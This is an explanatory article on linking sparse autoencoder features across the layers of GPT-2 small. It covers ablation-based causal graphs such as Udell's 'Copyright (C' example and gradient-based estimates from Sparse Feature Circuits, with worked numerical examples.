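# Linking and clustering sparse autoencoder features across the layers of GPT-2

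## What are sparse autoencoder features, and why link them across layers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Each activation is a long list of numbers that no human can read directly. The SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many features fire on something a person can recognise, such as the word "panic" or a phrase of thanks. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from the computations inside it.

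A language model processes text through a series of layers, but each SAE usually covers only one point in the model. Several groups have therefore tried to link features in successive layers into graphs, or to sort related features into clusters. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other language model.

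### GPT-2 small and its residual stream

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. One run of the model over a text, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "Barack", the logit of "Obama" should be high.

Researchers number the model's 12 layers from 0 to 11. (Older texts give it 117 million parameters; OpenAI later corrected the count to 124 million.) Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the information at each token position separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream, a running vector of 768 numbers at each position, and both add their output back to it:

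$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell)\big)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $x_0$ is the embedding, the vector the model starts with for each token. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

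*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because layers add to the stream, whatever layer 2 adds is still there at layer 7 unless a layer in between writes its negative. The paper reports hints that a few neurons and attention heads do this. Since all the layers share one 768-dimensional space, it at least makes sense to compare a direction at layer 4 with one at layer 5.

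### Why not read the neurons?

Many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes single neurons hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious place to look for meaning. The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are, if anything, less likely to be meaningful, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and get the same model.

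The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way can interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

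Those were toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition. So the success of SAEs is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem.

### How an SAE splits an activation

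Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models. The recipe has three steps. An encoder takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with one direction per feature and adds a bias. A function named ReLU then sets every negative result to zero. What survives are the feature activations $c_i$, and the decoder multiplies each of them by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds up the results (some SAEs also add a constant vector):

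$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

The penalty is on the sum of the activations because the number of active features has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The decoder vectors are usually fixed at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, without making the activations any sparser.

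As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activation is $x = (-1.12,\ 1.66)$ and three features have decoder directions $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions and no bias. The dot products are −1.12, 2 and about −0.66. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so only the second feature fires, with activation 2. The reconstruction is $2 d_2 = (-1.2,\ 1.6)$, which leaves an error of $(0.08,\ 0.06)$, with a squared length of 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.21$.

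The first feature at 0.125 and the second at 2.075 would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but the penalty would be 0.22, so the less accurate reconstruction with one feature has the lower loss. If $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.01, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, 0.022 against 0.03. The penalty also distorts the strength of the active feature, since at the original $\alpha$ an activation of 1.95 instead of 2 would reduce the loss slightly further, to 0.2075. How finely an SAE divides an activation into features therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no natural stopping point, which they take as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

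### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

Most work on linking features in GPT-2 small uses one set of SAEs. Joseph Bloom released these twelve SAEs, one per layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). They were trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Each has 24,576 features (32 for every dimension of the residual stream), for a total of about 295,000. Features are usually written as layer/index, so 4/3465 is feature 3465 of layer 4.

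Neuronpedia, a public website with feature dictionaries for many models, hosts these features. Its page for the layer-6 SAE, *6-RES-JB*, shows that the SAE sits at the input of its layer. A "layer 4" feature therefore describes the residual stream before layer 4 adds to it, and a link from a layer-4 feature to a layer-5 feature spans the attention and MLP of layer 4.

The table below shows Bloom's measurements for five of the layers. The last column is GPT-2's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real stream at that layer. The unmodified model's loss is 3.3.

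| Layer | Variance explained | Features active per token | Features that ever fire | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

These reconstructions are good, but the part they miss affects the model's predictions. At layer 11, the rise from 3.3 to 3.57 means the model's uncertainty grows from that of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among roughly 36. A graph made only of features leaves out whatever the model does with the missing part.

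The growing number of active features is also partly an artefact of training. The vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. Squared error grows with the square of their length, while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it. Because Bloom used the same penalty coefficient in every layer, training pushed less hard for sparsity in the later ones. The dictionaries of layer 2 and layer 9 therefore differ in granularity, apart from any difference in what their features represent.

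This SAE design is now old. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs of this standard type serve mainly as a baseline for newer ones, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists later dictionaries for the same model, including one from OpenAI. The design's age matters less for a study of links than for a study of the best possible features, but a flaw in the dictionary can still be mistaken for a property of GPT-2.

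### Where a feature's label comes from

Training gives each feature an index and two vectors but no name, so researchers name it afterwards. They look at the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and at the tokens it promotes. To find those tokens, they pass the decoder direction through the unembedding and see which logits rise. For example, one layer-2 feature in Bloom's set promotes the first names of presidents, and a layer-5 feature fires on short passages containing thanks or apologies.

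There are hundreds of thousands of features, so people use another language model to label most of them. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, GPT-4 received five text fragments on which a feature fired strongly, together with the activation on each token, and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used only that explanation to predict how the feature would fire on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one of their Pythia dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label that scored −0.11, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds reasonable but didn't help GPT-3.5 predict the feature's activations.

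Labels for Bloom's features have the same problem. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) followed a chain of six features through layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2 small, each with a correlation of at least 0.96 to a feature in the next layer. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 labeled three of them "instances of the word 'panic'" (2/20272), "Words related to feelings of fear or distress" (3/18762) and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" (4/17895). Someone matching features by label would probably not have grouped these three together.

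### What a link between layers could mean

Bloom trained a separate SAE on each layer, so the training doesn't identify which feature of layer 5 continues feature 4/3465, or which features of layer 5 the model computes from it. Features 4/3465 and 5/3465 share an index only by chance. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, although frequent and clear-cut features tend to be stable.

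When a feature has no counterpart in the next layer, therefore, GPT-2 may have dropped or transformed the information, or the next SAE may have divided it up differently. For example, a feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* addresses this problem by training a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers together. The more common approach keeps the separate dictionaries and looks for links between them afterwards, and "link" can then mean three different things.

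**An intervention on one feature changes the other.** The standard intervention is ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero (or to its average), running the rest of the forward pass, and measuring what changes. Setting the activation to zero amounts to subtracting $c_i d_i$ from the stream. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the second feature leaves the reconstruction error, $(0.08,\ 0.06)$. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a Pythia feature that fires on apostrophes and found that the main effect was a lower logit for "s", as expected. To test a link, one measures the change in a later layer's feature instead of a logit.

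**The two features fire together.** Researchers count how often both features are active on the same token across a large body of text, or correlate how strongly they activate. The result depends on the texts as much as on the model. For example, two features may both respond to "panic" by separate routes, so they always fire together even though switching one off doesn't affect the other.

**The two features point the same way.** The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by their lengths:

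$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the example above, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have a cosine of −0.28. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.9 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Ablation shows that a later feature depends on an earlier one, but not whether the later feature is a continuation or something new. Comparing their directions helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose that layer 4 did nothing at all. The subtraction of $c_i d_i$ would then reach layer 5 unchanged, and any layer-5 feature whose encoder direction lies along $d_i$ would drop. Ablation would show a strong causal link even though layer 4 computed nothing. If the MLP of layer 4 instead responds to the feature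 by writing something in a new direction, ablation can again show a strong effect, but the cosine between the two features' directions would be near zero. Co-firing can disagree with both measures. Balcells and colleagues found only a weak relation in GPT-2 small between the correlation of two features and the effect of ablating one on the other.

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Two adjacent layers have about 604 million possible pairs of features. Cosine similarity needs only the SAE weights, and co-firing needs one pass over a body of text. Ablation needs a new run of the model for every feature switched off, on every text. The first graphs used ablation but limited the computation by starting from a single target feature and working backwards.

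## How does switching off one feature at a time yield a causal graph?

Cunningham and colleagues first targeted a feature for closing brackets in the last layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The feature fires on text inside parentheses. When they passed its direction through the unembedding, the top tokens were all variants of the closing bracket. They therefore knew how the feature affects the output, but still had to find out what makes it fire.

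Cunningham and colleagues found the maximum activation, M, of feature 5/2027 in their data, and sampled 20 passages on which its activation was between M/2 and M. They then reran the model on those passages, ablating one layer-4 feature at a time, and ranked the layer-4 features by how much each ablation lowered the activation of 5/2027. Applying the same procedure to the highest-ranked features identifies the layer-3 features that affect them, and so on back through the layers. This gives a small tree in which thicker edges show stronger effects. They expected the earlier layers to detect situations that come before a closing bracket, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. They also noticed that many features in different layers had similar meanings and often pointed in similar directions.

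That tree is for a single feature the researchers had picked. In July 2024, David Udell asked in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* whether models trained on ordinary text are this readable in general. He moved to GPT-2 small and Bloom's SAEs. His procedure starts from a prompt rather than a target feature and looks for the strongest links between any two neighbouring layers.

### From ablations to a graph

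1. Fix a prompt and choose one token position in it.
2. Take one feature of layer N, set its activation to zero, and run the rest of the model.
3. Read off every feature of layer N+1 and subtract its value in an unaltered run. Each difference is the weight of an edge from the ablated feature to the later one, and it can be positive or negative.
4. Do this for every feature of every layer that has a next layer.
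5. For each pair of neighbouring layers, keep only the k edges with the largest magnitude, where k is a number the researcher chooses.
6. Of those, keep only the edges that join up into paths longer than one step.

The last two steps strongly affect the graph's shape. The cut at k favours features that fire strongly, because zeroing a large activation removes more from the residual stream. The rule about paths then removes any feature that has a strong effect on the next layer but no strong link before or after that, so the remaining graph is made of chains by construction.

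The version of the code that Udell printed zeroes the feature at every position in the prompt, including those before the chosen one. An edge can therefore include an effect that attention carried over from an earlier token.

According to Udell, running time and memory both grow with the number of features in the SAE. With 24,576 features in each of the 11 layers that have a successor, the procedure he describes takes about 270,000 ablated runs for a single prompt. Balcells and colleagues put the number of possible edges between adjacent layers at about 6 billion. Most of the ablated runs change nothing because the feature being zeroed is already at zero. At most about 70 features per layer fire on an average token, so a three-token prompt should have at most a couple of hundred active features per layer, and ablating only those would give the same graph. To scale the approach, Udell pointed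 to the gradient method of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which approximates such graphs without a separate run for every feature.

### Keeping the SAE's error out of the measurement

Encoding the stream, setting a feature to zero, and giving the model the decoded result in place of the original stream switches off the feature, but it also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. This error is present even with every feature left on, and in Bloom's measurements it was enough to raise GPT-2's loss.

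To see what this would do to the edges, write $x$ for the stream at layer N, $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction, and $g_j(\cdot)$ for the activation that feature $j$ of the next layer takes when the model continues from a given stream. With the obvious method, the measured effect of ablating feature $i$ would be

$$g_j(\hat{x} - c_i d_i) - g_j(x) = \big[g_j(\hat{x} - c_i d_i) - g_j(\hat{x})\big] + \big[g_j(\hat{x}) - g_j(x)\big]$$

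The first bracket is an effect of the ablation, and the second is the damage from swapping in the reconstruction. The second bracket doesn't depend on $i$, so it would add the same amount to the measurement for every feature of layer N, including those that never fired on the prompt. For a weakly active feature, it could easily be larger than the first.

Udell's code avoids this by decoding twice, once with all the features and once with feature $i$ at zero, and adding only the difference to the original stream:

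$$x' = x + (\hat{x}_{-i} - \hat{x}) = x - c_i d_i$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream was $(-1.12,\ 1.66)$ and the reconstruction was $(-1.2,\ 1.6)$, with only the second feature active. Suppose a researcher ablates the first feature. The obvious method moves the stream to $(-1.2,\ 1.6)$, even though that feature was already inactive. Udell's method leaves the stream unchanged.

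Because the decoder is linear, this edit exactly cancels the autoencoder's reconstruction error at the layer where the ablation happens. His comment in the code, "hopefully canceling out autoencoder mangling", is therefore more cautious than it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues had used the same kind of edit to transfer feature activations from one sentence to another, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses it to remove whole sets of features from GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models.

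However, the error kept in the stream, which is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, still influences the next layer, and no node in the graph represents it. If GPT-2 stores some of its information about an open bracket in this error, ablating the bracket feature leaves that information in place, and the edge will look weaker than the model's real dependence on the bracket.

### Four graphs for "Copyright (C"

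Udell's worked example is the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 splits into the tokens "Copyright", "(" and "C". After the last token, the model gives ")" a probability of 82.3%, followed by "VS" at 0.9%. Most of the other top candidates are also pairs of capital letters, such as "BD" and "SP", which would make the C the start of an abbreviation.

The procedure returned four separate graphs. Udell assigned each a theme based on its features, and later tested each one by ablating a path with one feature per layer.

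| Theme of the features | Layers of the path Udell ablated |
|---|---|
| Being inside a bracket | 3 to 7 |
| Words beginning with C | 3 to 9 |
| Words beginning with C | 1 to 10 |
| Acronyms | 4 to 10 |

The C-words make sense because a lone "C" in GPT-2's tokenization is often the first piece of a longer word, and Bloom had already found a layer-2 feature that fires on "c" in this situation. It's more surprising that C-words account for two of the four graphs, since none of the eight most likely next tokens completes an ordinary lowercase word. This happens because an edge measures an effect on the next layer's features, not on the output, so a strong path can belong to a continuation that the model ends up hardly predicting.

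Each node in the graphs is one feature, drawn as a box with some text on which it fires and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. A red arrow between two boxes means that zeroing the earlier feature lowered the later one, so the earlier feature normally supports it. A blue arrow means that zeroing the earlier feature raised the later one, so the earlier feature normally suppresses it. In the token rows, however, blue marks the tokens a feature promotes. Because activations can't fall below zero, a red arrow always leads to a feature that was already firing on the prompt, while a blue arrow can lead to one that was inactive.

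An edge measures the effect of setting a feature to zero, which may not predict the effect of smaller changes well. Udell checked this for one link, from 3/953 to 4/7780, by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by a range of other factors. The later feature responded almost linearly, with a single discontinuity. For that pair, at least, it seems reasonable to read the edge as the rate at which the later feature changes with the earlier one, as well as the total effect of removing the earlier one.

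The four graphs aren't independent, because two layer-11 features, 11/667 and 11/8100, appear in both the acronym graph and one of the C-word graphs. Udell points out that the C-word graph pushes them strongly up while the acronym graph pushes them strongly down. Neuronpedia labels 11/667 "numerical statistics and percentages", which doesn't fit the idea that the two graphs represent competing guesses about the letter C. The tokens it promotes most include "Raspberry", "Xiaomi" and "Belfast". It also fires on 1.8% of all tokens, and Bloom found features that fire on more than about 1% generally hard to interpret. The signs of the two effects are clear enough, but nobody has a good explanation for why they differ.

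### Where a path begins and ends

None of the four graphs connects to layer 0, whose SAE takes the embeddings as input. The longest path starts at layer 1. Udell suspects that these directions are absent from the residual stream at the start and that attention layers add them.

This must be at least partly right for the bracket path. The embedding at the last position encodes only the token "C" and its position in the text, so it contains no information about the open bracket one token back. Only attention moves information between positions. The argument is weaker for the C-words, because the embedding of "C" identifies the letter.

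The filter may also contribute to the missing link to layer 0. Since Udell keeps k edges for every pair of layers, some edges from layer 0 to layer 1 always remain after the first cut. They then disappear if none of them ends at a feature with a strong edge to layer 2. Because the printed code also zeroes features at the earlier positions, an attention head that copies information from a single strong "(" feature should produce its own edge. If several features share that information, each edge may be too weak to be kept. The missing link is therefore compatible with Udell's explanation, but it would also occur if the early layers spread the same information across more features.

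With those cautions, a path can suggest which layers create and remove a feature. Each of Bloom's SAEs sits at the input of its layer, so a path that begins at layer 3, like the one for brackets, suggests that layer 2 wrote the feature into the stream. If a path ends at some layer because the feature has no successor in the next SAE, that layer has presumably erased the information or turned it into something else. Udell describes this as seeing where a hypothesis about the next token first appears and where the model erases it. However, the endpoints also depend on k and on how the next SAE divides the stream into features.

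### The residual stream as working memory

Udell interprets the four graphs as showing that the residual stream is the working memory of a forward pass. He compares the layers to software modules that use the stream as a scratchpad for the running hypothesis about the next token. He distinguishes this from the usual statement that layers read from and write to the stream, which only describes the architecture. He claims that the stream's contents are also easy to interpret, in that a few strong features sustain themselves from layer to layer and each path deals with one meaning.

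Some of this would be true of almost any transformer, because features persist by default in a residual stream and a procedure that keeps only chains will mostly find features that persist. But it wasn't guaranteed that SAEs trained separately on each layer would contain recognisable counterparts of the same feature over seven or ten layers, or that those features would fit the prompt. The graphs are evidence of both, from one prompt of three tokens.

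"Memory" also implies that something later uses the stored information. An edge from a bracket feature to the next layer's bracket feature doesn't establish this, because the same chain would appear even if nothing used the information. Udell partly checked for such use by ablating whole paths on other prompts and looking at the predicted tokens.

The graphs also leave out the layers' own work. All the nodes are features of the residual stream, so everything that attention and the MLP do in layer N is folded into the edges from N to N+1. Let $w_j$ be the encoder direction of a later feature $j$, and let $\Delta\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{MLP}$ be the changes in the two parts' outputs when feature $i$ goes to zero. Looking at the last token position, the input to feature $j$, before its ReLU, then changes by

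$$-c_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i) + w_j \cdot (\Delta\mathrm{Attn} + \Delta\mathrm{MLP})$$

The first term comes from the stream carrying the feature forward, and only the second involves any computation. Suppose $c_i$ is 10 and $w_j \cdot d_i$ is 0.9, so the first term is −9. If the later feature drops by 9, the layer added nothing on balance. If it drops by 14, the layer had been amplifying the feature, and if it drops by only 4, the layer made up for some of the loss. Udell's graphs would show all three cases as red arrows, so a reader who sees only the arrow can't tell them apart.

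Udell acknowledges that the graphs show the "what" and the "where" of the model's processing, but that finding the "how" requires studying the layer responsible. For the bracket path, that means finding out which attention heads in layer 2 attended to the "(" and whether the MLP then changed the information they moved. A graph could include those steps only if attention and MLP outputs had their own nodes.

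## Can gradients stand in for switching features off?

Udell's procedure is feasible for a three-token prompt because it ablates only the features that fire. But suppose a researcher has a 20-token prompt, treats each feature at each token position as a separate node, and adds SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs, giving each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers three sets of features. With about 50 active features per set at each position, one prompt requires 20 × 36 × 50 = 36,000 ablated runs, and averaging over 100 prompts requires 3.6 million.

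In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues estimate the effects of all these ablations from gradients. The gradient of an output number with respect to a feature is the rate at which the number changes when the feature's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training neural networks, computes this rate for every quantity inside the model in one backward pass. The team applied the method to Pythia-70M, for which they trained their own SAEs, and to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google with publicly available SAEs. They didn't study GPT-2, but Udell's group later applied a variant of the method to it.

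### The effect of a feature and its estimate

The method starts from a metric $m$, a single number that depends on the model's output. For subject-verb agreement, this could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". It also needs two inputs that differ in the relevant respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). The indirect effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the clean input with that one activation forced to its value on the patch input:

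$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". Its indirect effect is the rise in $m$ when the model runs on "The teacher" with this feature set to 4. A feature for words about schools may have the same activation on both inputs, and its indirect effect is then zero. Comparing the two inputs therefore picks out the features that carry grammatical number and leaves out those that only identify the topic. When a text has no natural counterpart, Marks and colleagues set the activation to zero instead, which is ordinary ablation.

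Measuring this exactly takes one run per feature. The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If the metric $m$ rises by 0.3 per unit of the plural feature's activation, and that activation rises by 4, the estimated change in $m$ is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. For an ablation that sets the activation $a$ to zero, the estimate is $-a \,\partial m/\partial a$. Two forward passes give the activations on both inputs and one backward pass gives the gradients, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every feature in the model.

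### Reconstruction errors as nodes

Udell's ablations left the SAE's reconstruction error in the stream but gave it no place in the graph. *Sparse Feature Circuits* makes it a node of its own. The method writes each activation vector as its features plus the error $\epsilon$ (and a constant $b$):

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b + \epsilon$$

This changes nothing in the forward pass, because the right-hand side equals $x$. It does let the researcher ask how much each term contributes. By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is the gradient for the whole vector, projected onto the feature's decoder direction:

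$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot d_i$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second feature had activation 2 and direction $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the error was $(0.08,\ 0.06)$. Suppose the gradient of the metric with respect to $x$ is $(1,\ 2)$. Its dot product with the feature's direction is 1.0, so the feature contributes 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 to the metric. The error contributes 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. The total is 2.2, which equals the dot product of the gradient with $x$ itself. About 9% of the estimated effect therefore comes from the error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary can't describe.

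Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute the feature gradients. If the program recomputed the error as $x - \hat{x}$, a small rise in a feature would change $\hat{x}$ and the error by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum would stay the same, so every feature would get a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues also copy the gradient from the SAE's output straight back to its input, so that earlier layers still receive the exact gradient of the original model.

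In the first version of the work, which covered only Pythia, errors made up 1–15% of the activation variance. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in graphs built on better SAEs. An error node is still a whole vector with no label, and it may combine many unrelated things. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* investigates what error nodes contain, including whether they hold logical combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive.

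### Choosing nodes and connecting them

After averaging the scores over a set of examples, the researcher keeps every node whose score exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. The edges come next. For an earlier node $u$ and a later node $d$, the weight is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\; \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{nodes between held fixed}} (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

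The last factor is the change in the earlier node. The middle factor converts that change into a change in the later node, and the first factor converts the later node's change into a change in the metric. Edges below a second threshold, $T_E$, are removed.

The first factor gives zero weight to any edge into a feature with no influence on the metric, so a chain of such features should drop out of the graph. Udell's ablation graphs have no counterpart to this factor.

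The time needed to compute the node scores doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, but this isn't true of the whole method, which Udell describes as running in constant time. Edges take more compute because each later node needs its own backward pass, which is a good reason to discard most of the nodes before computing edges.

The thresholds largely determine the size of the graph. Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the main verb has to agree with the noun before the relative clause. In Pythia, they set $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ and obtained 86 nodes. In Gemma, they used 0.073 and 0.007 and obtained 223. They chose these values by hand to keep the number of features to label manageable, so the node counts don't measure how many features the task requires in each model.

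Scoring nodes one at a time also has a weakness that changing the threshold can't fix. If either of two features is enough to produce "are", removing just one changes little, so both can score near zero and be left out of the graph. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead describes training an on/off mask over all the features together. According to its interim results, the mask works significantly better than thresholding gradient-based scores.

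### The version for GPT-2 small

Udell's group worked with single prompts and SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Their metric is the loss $L$, the negative log probability of the target token. A node's value is the feature's activation times the derivative of the loss:

$$n_f = f\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 and a derivative of −0.05. Its value is their product, −0.4, so it lowers the loss by an estimated 0.4. Removing the feature should raise the loss by 0.4 and cut the probability of the target token by about a third. An indirect effect has the opposite sign because it measures the change caused by the removal.

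The group keeps the features with the largest absolute values at every sublayer and computes the edges between them. They describe an edge as the contribution of feature $i$ to the loss by way of feature $j$, which by the chain rule is

$$f_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j}$$

They then correct for effects counted twice and keep the part of the graph that leads to the logits.

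This version is simpler than the original in two ways that affect the result. It uses only SAE features as nodes, so the graph again leaves out the reconstruction errors. It also selects the strongest features from each sublayer separately, so every sublayer has features in the graph even if nothing important happens there. A global threshold can leave such a layer empty.

### Counting each effect once

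The correction matters because a plain derivative includes every route from one node to another. Suppose three nodes are related by $b = 2a$ and $c = 3b + 0.5a$. Raising $a$ by 1 raises $b$ by 2, which raises $c$ by 6, and $a$ also adds 0.5 to $c$ directly. The total effect of $a$ on $c$ is 6.5 per unit, but the direct edge is only 0.5. A graph that showed 6.5 on the edge from $a$ to $c$ as well as the path through $b$ would count that path twice, giving a combined effect of 12.5.

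In GPT-2, this problem arises within every layer. Each layer has four nodes: the residual stream before the layer (A), the attention output (B), the MLP output (C) and the residual stream after the layer (D). B depends on A, C depends on A and B, and D is the sum of A, B and C, so each node can affect every later one.

| Edge | Indirect paths to subtract |
|---|---|
| A→B, B→C, C→D | none |
| A→C | A→B→C |
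| B→D | B→C→D |
| A→D | A→B→D, A→C→D, A→B→C→D |

The subtraction has to use direct edges. With the numbers above for A, B and C, and a direct effect of 1 from each of them on D, the total effect of A on D is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 6 = 9.5. Subtracting the three indirect paths leaves the correct direct effect of 1. Multiplying total effects instead would subtract 2 × 4 for the route through B and 6.5 × 1 for the route through C. This gives −5 because the path through both B and C is subtracted twice.

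Pythia avoids this complication because the attention and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so neither feeds the other. The first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* subtracted products of derivatives, which is safe in that architecture. The later version, which added Gemma, uses the definition above and holds the intermediate nodes constant during the backward pass, which gives the direct edge without subtraction.

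The correction also makes the graph more informative about what a layer does. With the attention and MLP outputs held fixed, A can affect D only through the residual stream, so the direct edge covers only that path. The layer's own effect, which Udell's ablation graphs included in the direct edge, now appears on the edges through B and C. However, if the correction covers only the selected nodes, the "direct" edge still includes any effect that runs through a discarded feature or a reconstruction error.

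### When is a derivative a fair stand-in?

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a feature's activation, while an ablation sets that activation to zero. The two agree if the response is linear between the feature's actual activation and zero. Udell's sweep of 3/953 moved 4/7780 almost linearly, which is evidence that this can hold in GPT-2 small. He saw the same pattern, including its one discontinuity, with a second set of coefficients on a scale ten times as wide.

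The discontinuity could be a corner where a ReLU switches on or off, or a steep stretch between two sampled points. It is unlikely to be a literal jump, because every operation between those two features is continuous. A corner makes the gradient estimate inaccurate only if it lies between the coefficients 0 and 1. The sweep covers only one pair of features in neighbouring layers, with a single layer's attention and MLP between them, whereas an effect on the final output passes through many more nonlinear steps.

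To reduce the error, Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the derivative over $N = 10$ points on the way from the patch value to the clean value:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9$$

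Three invented cases show where the simple estimate fails and how much the average helps. In each, the ablation sets the feature to zero.

| Case | True effect | Simple estimate | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 6)$, with $a = 10$ | −4 | −10 | −3 |
| The later feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - a)$, with $a = 5$ | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| The feature adds 10 to the target's logit, and the target has a probability of 99.9% | loss +3.14 | loss +0.01 | loss +3.62 |

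In the first case, the later feature reaches zero after 40% of the change and can't fall any further, but the derivative-based estimate is calculated as if it kept falling at the same rate. In the second, the earlier feature holds the later one below its threshold. A small change to the earlier feature has no effect, so the estimate is zero, although fully ablating it would switch the later feature on. Udell's ablation graphs can include edges of this second kind, but a graph built from simple derivatives misses all of them.

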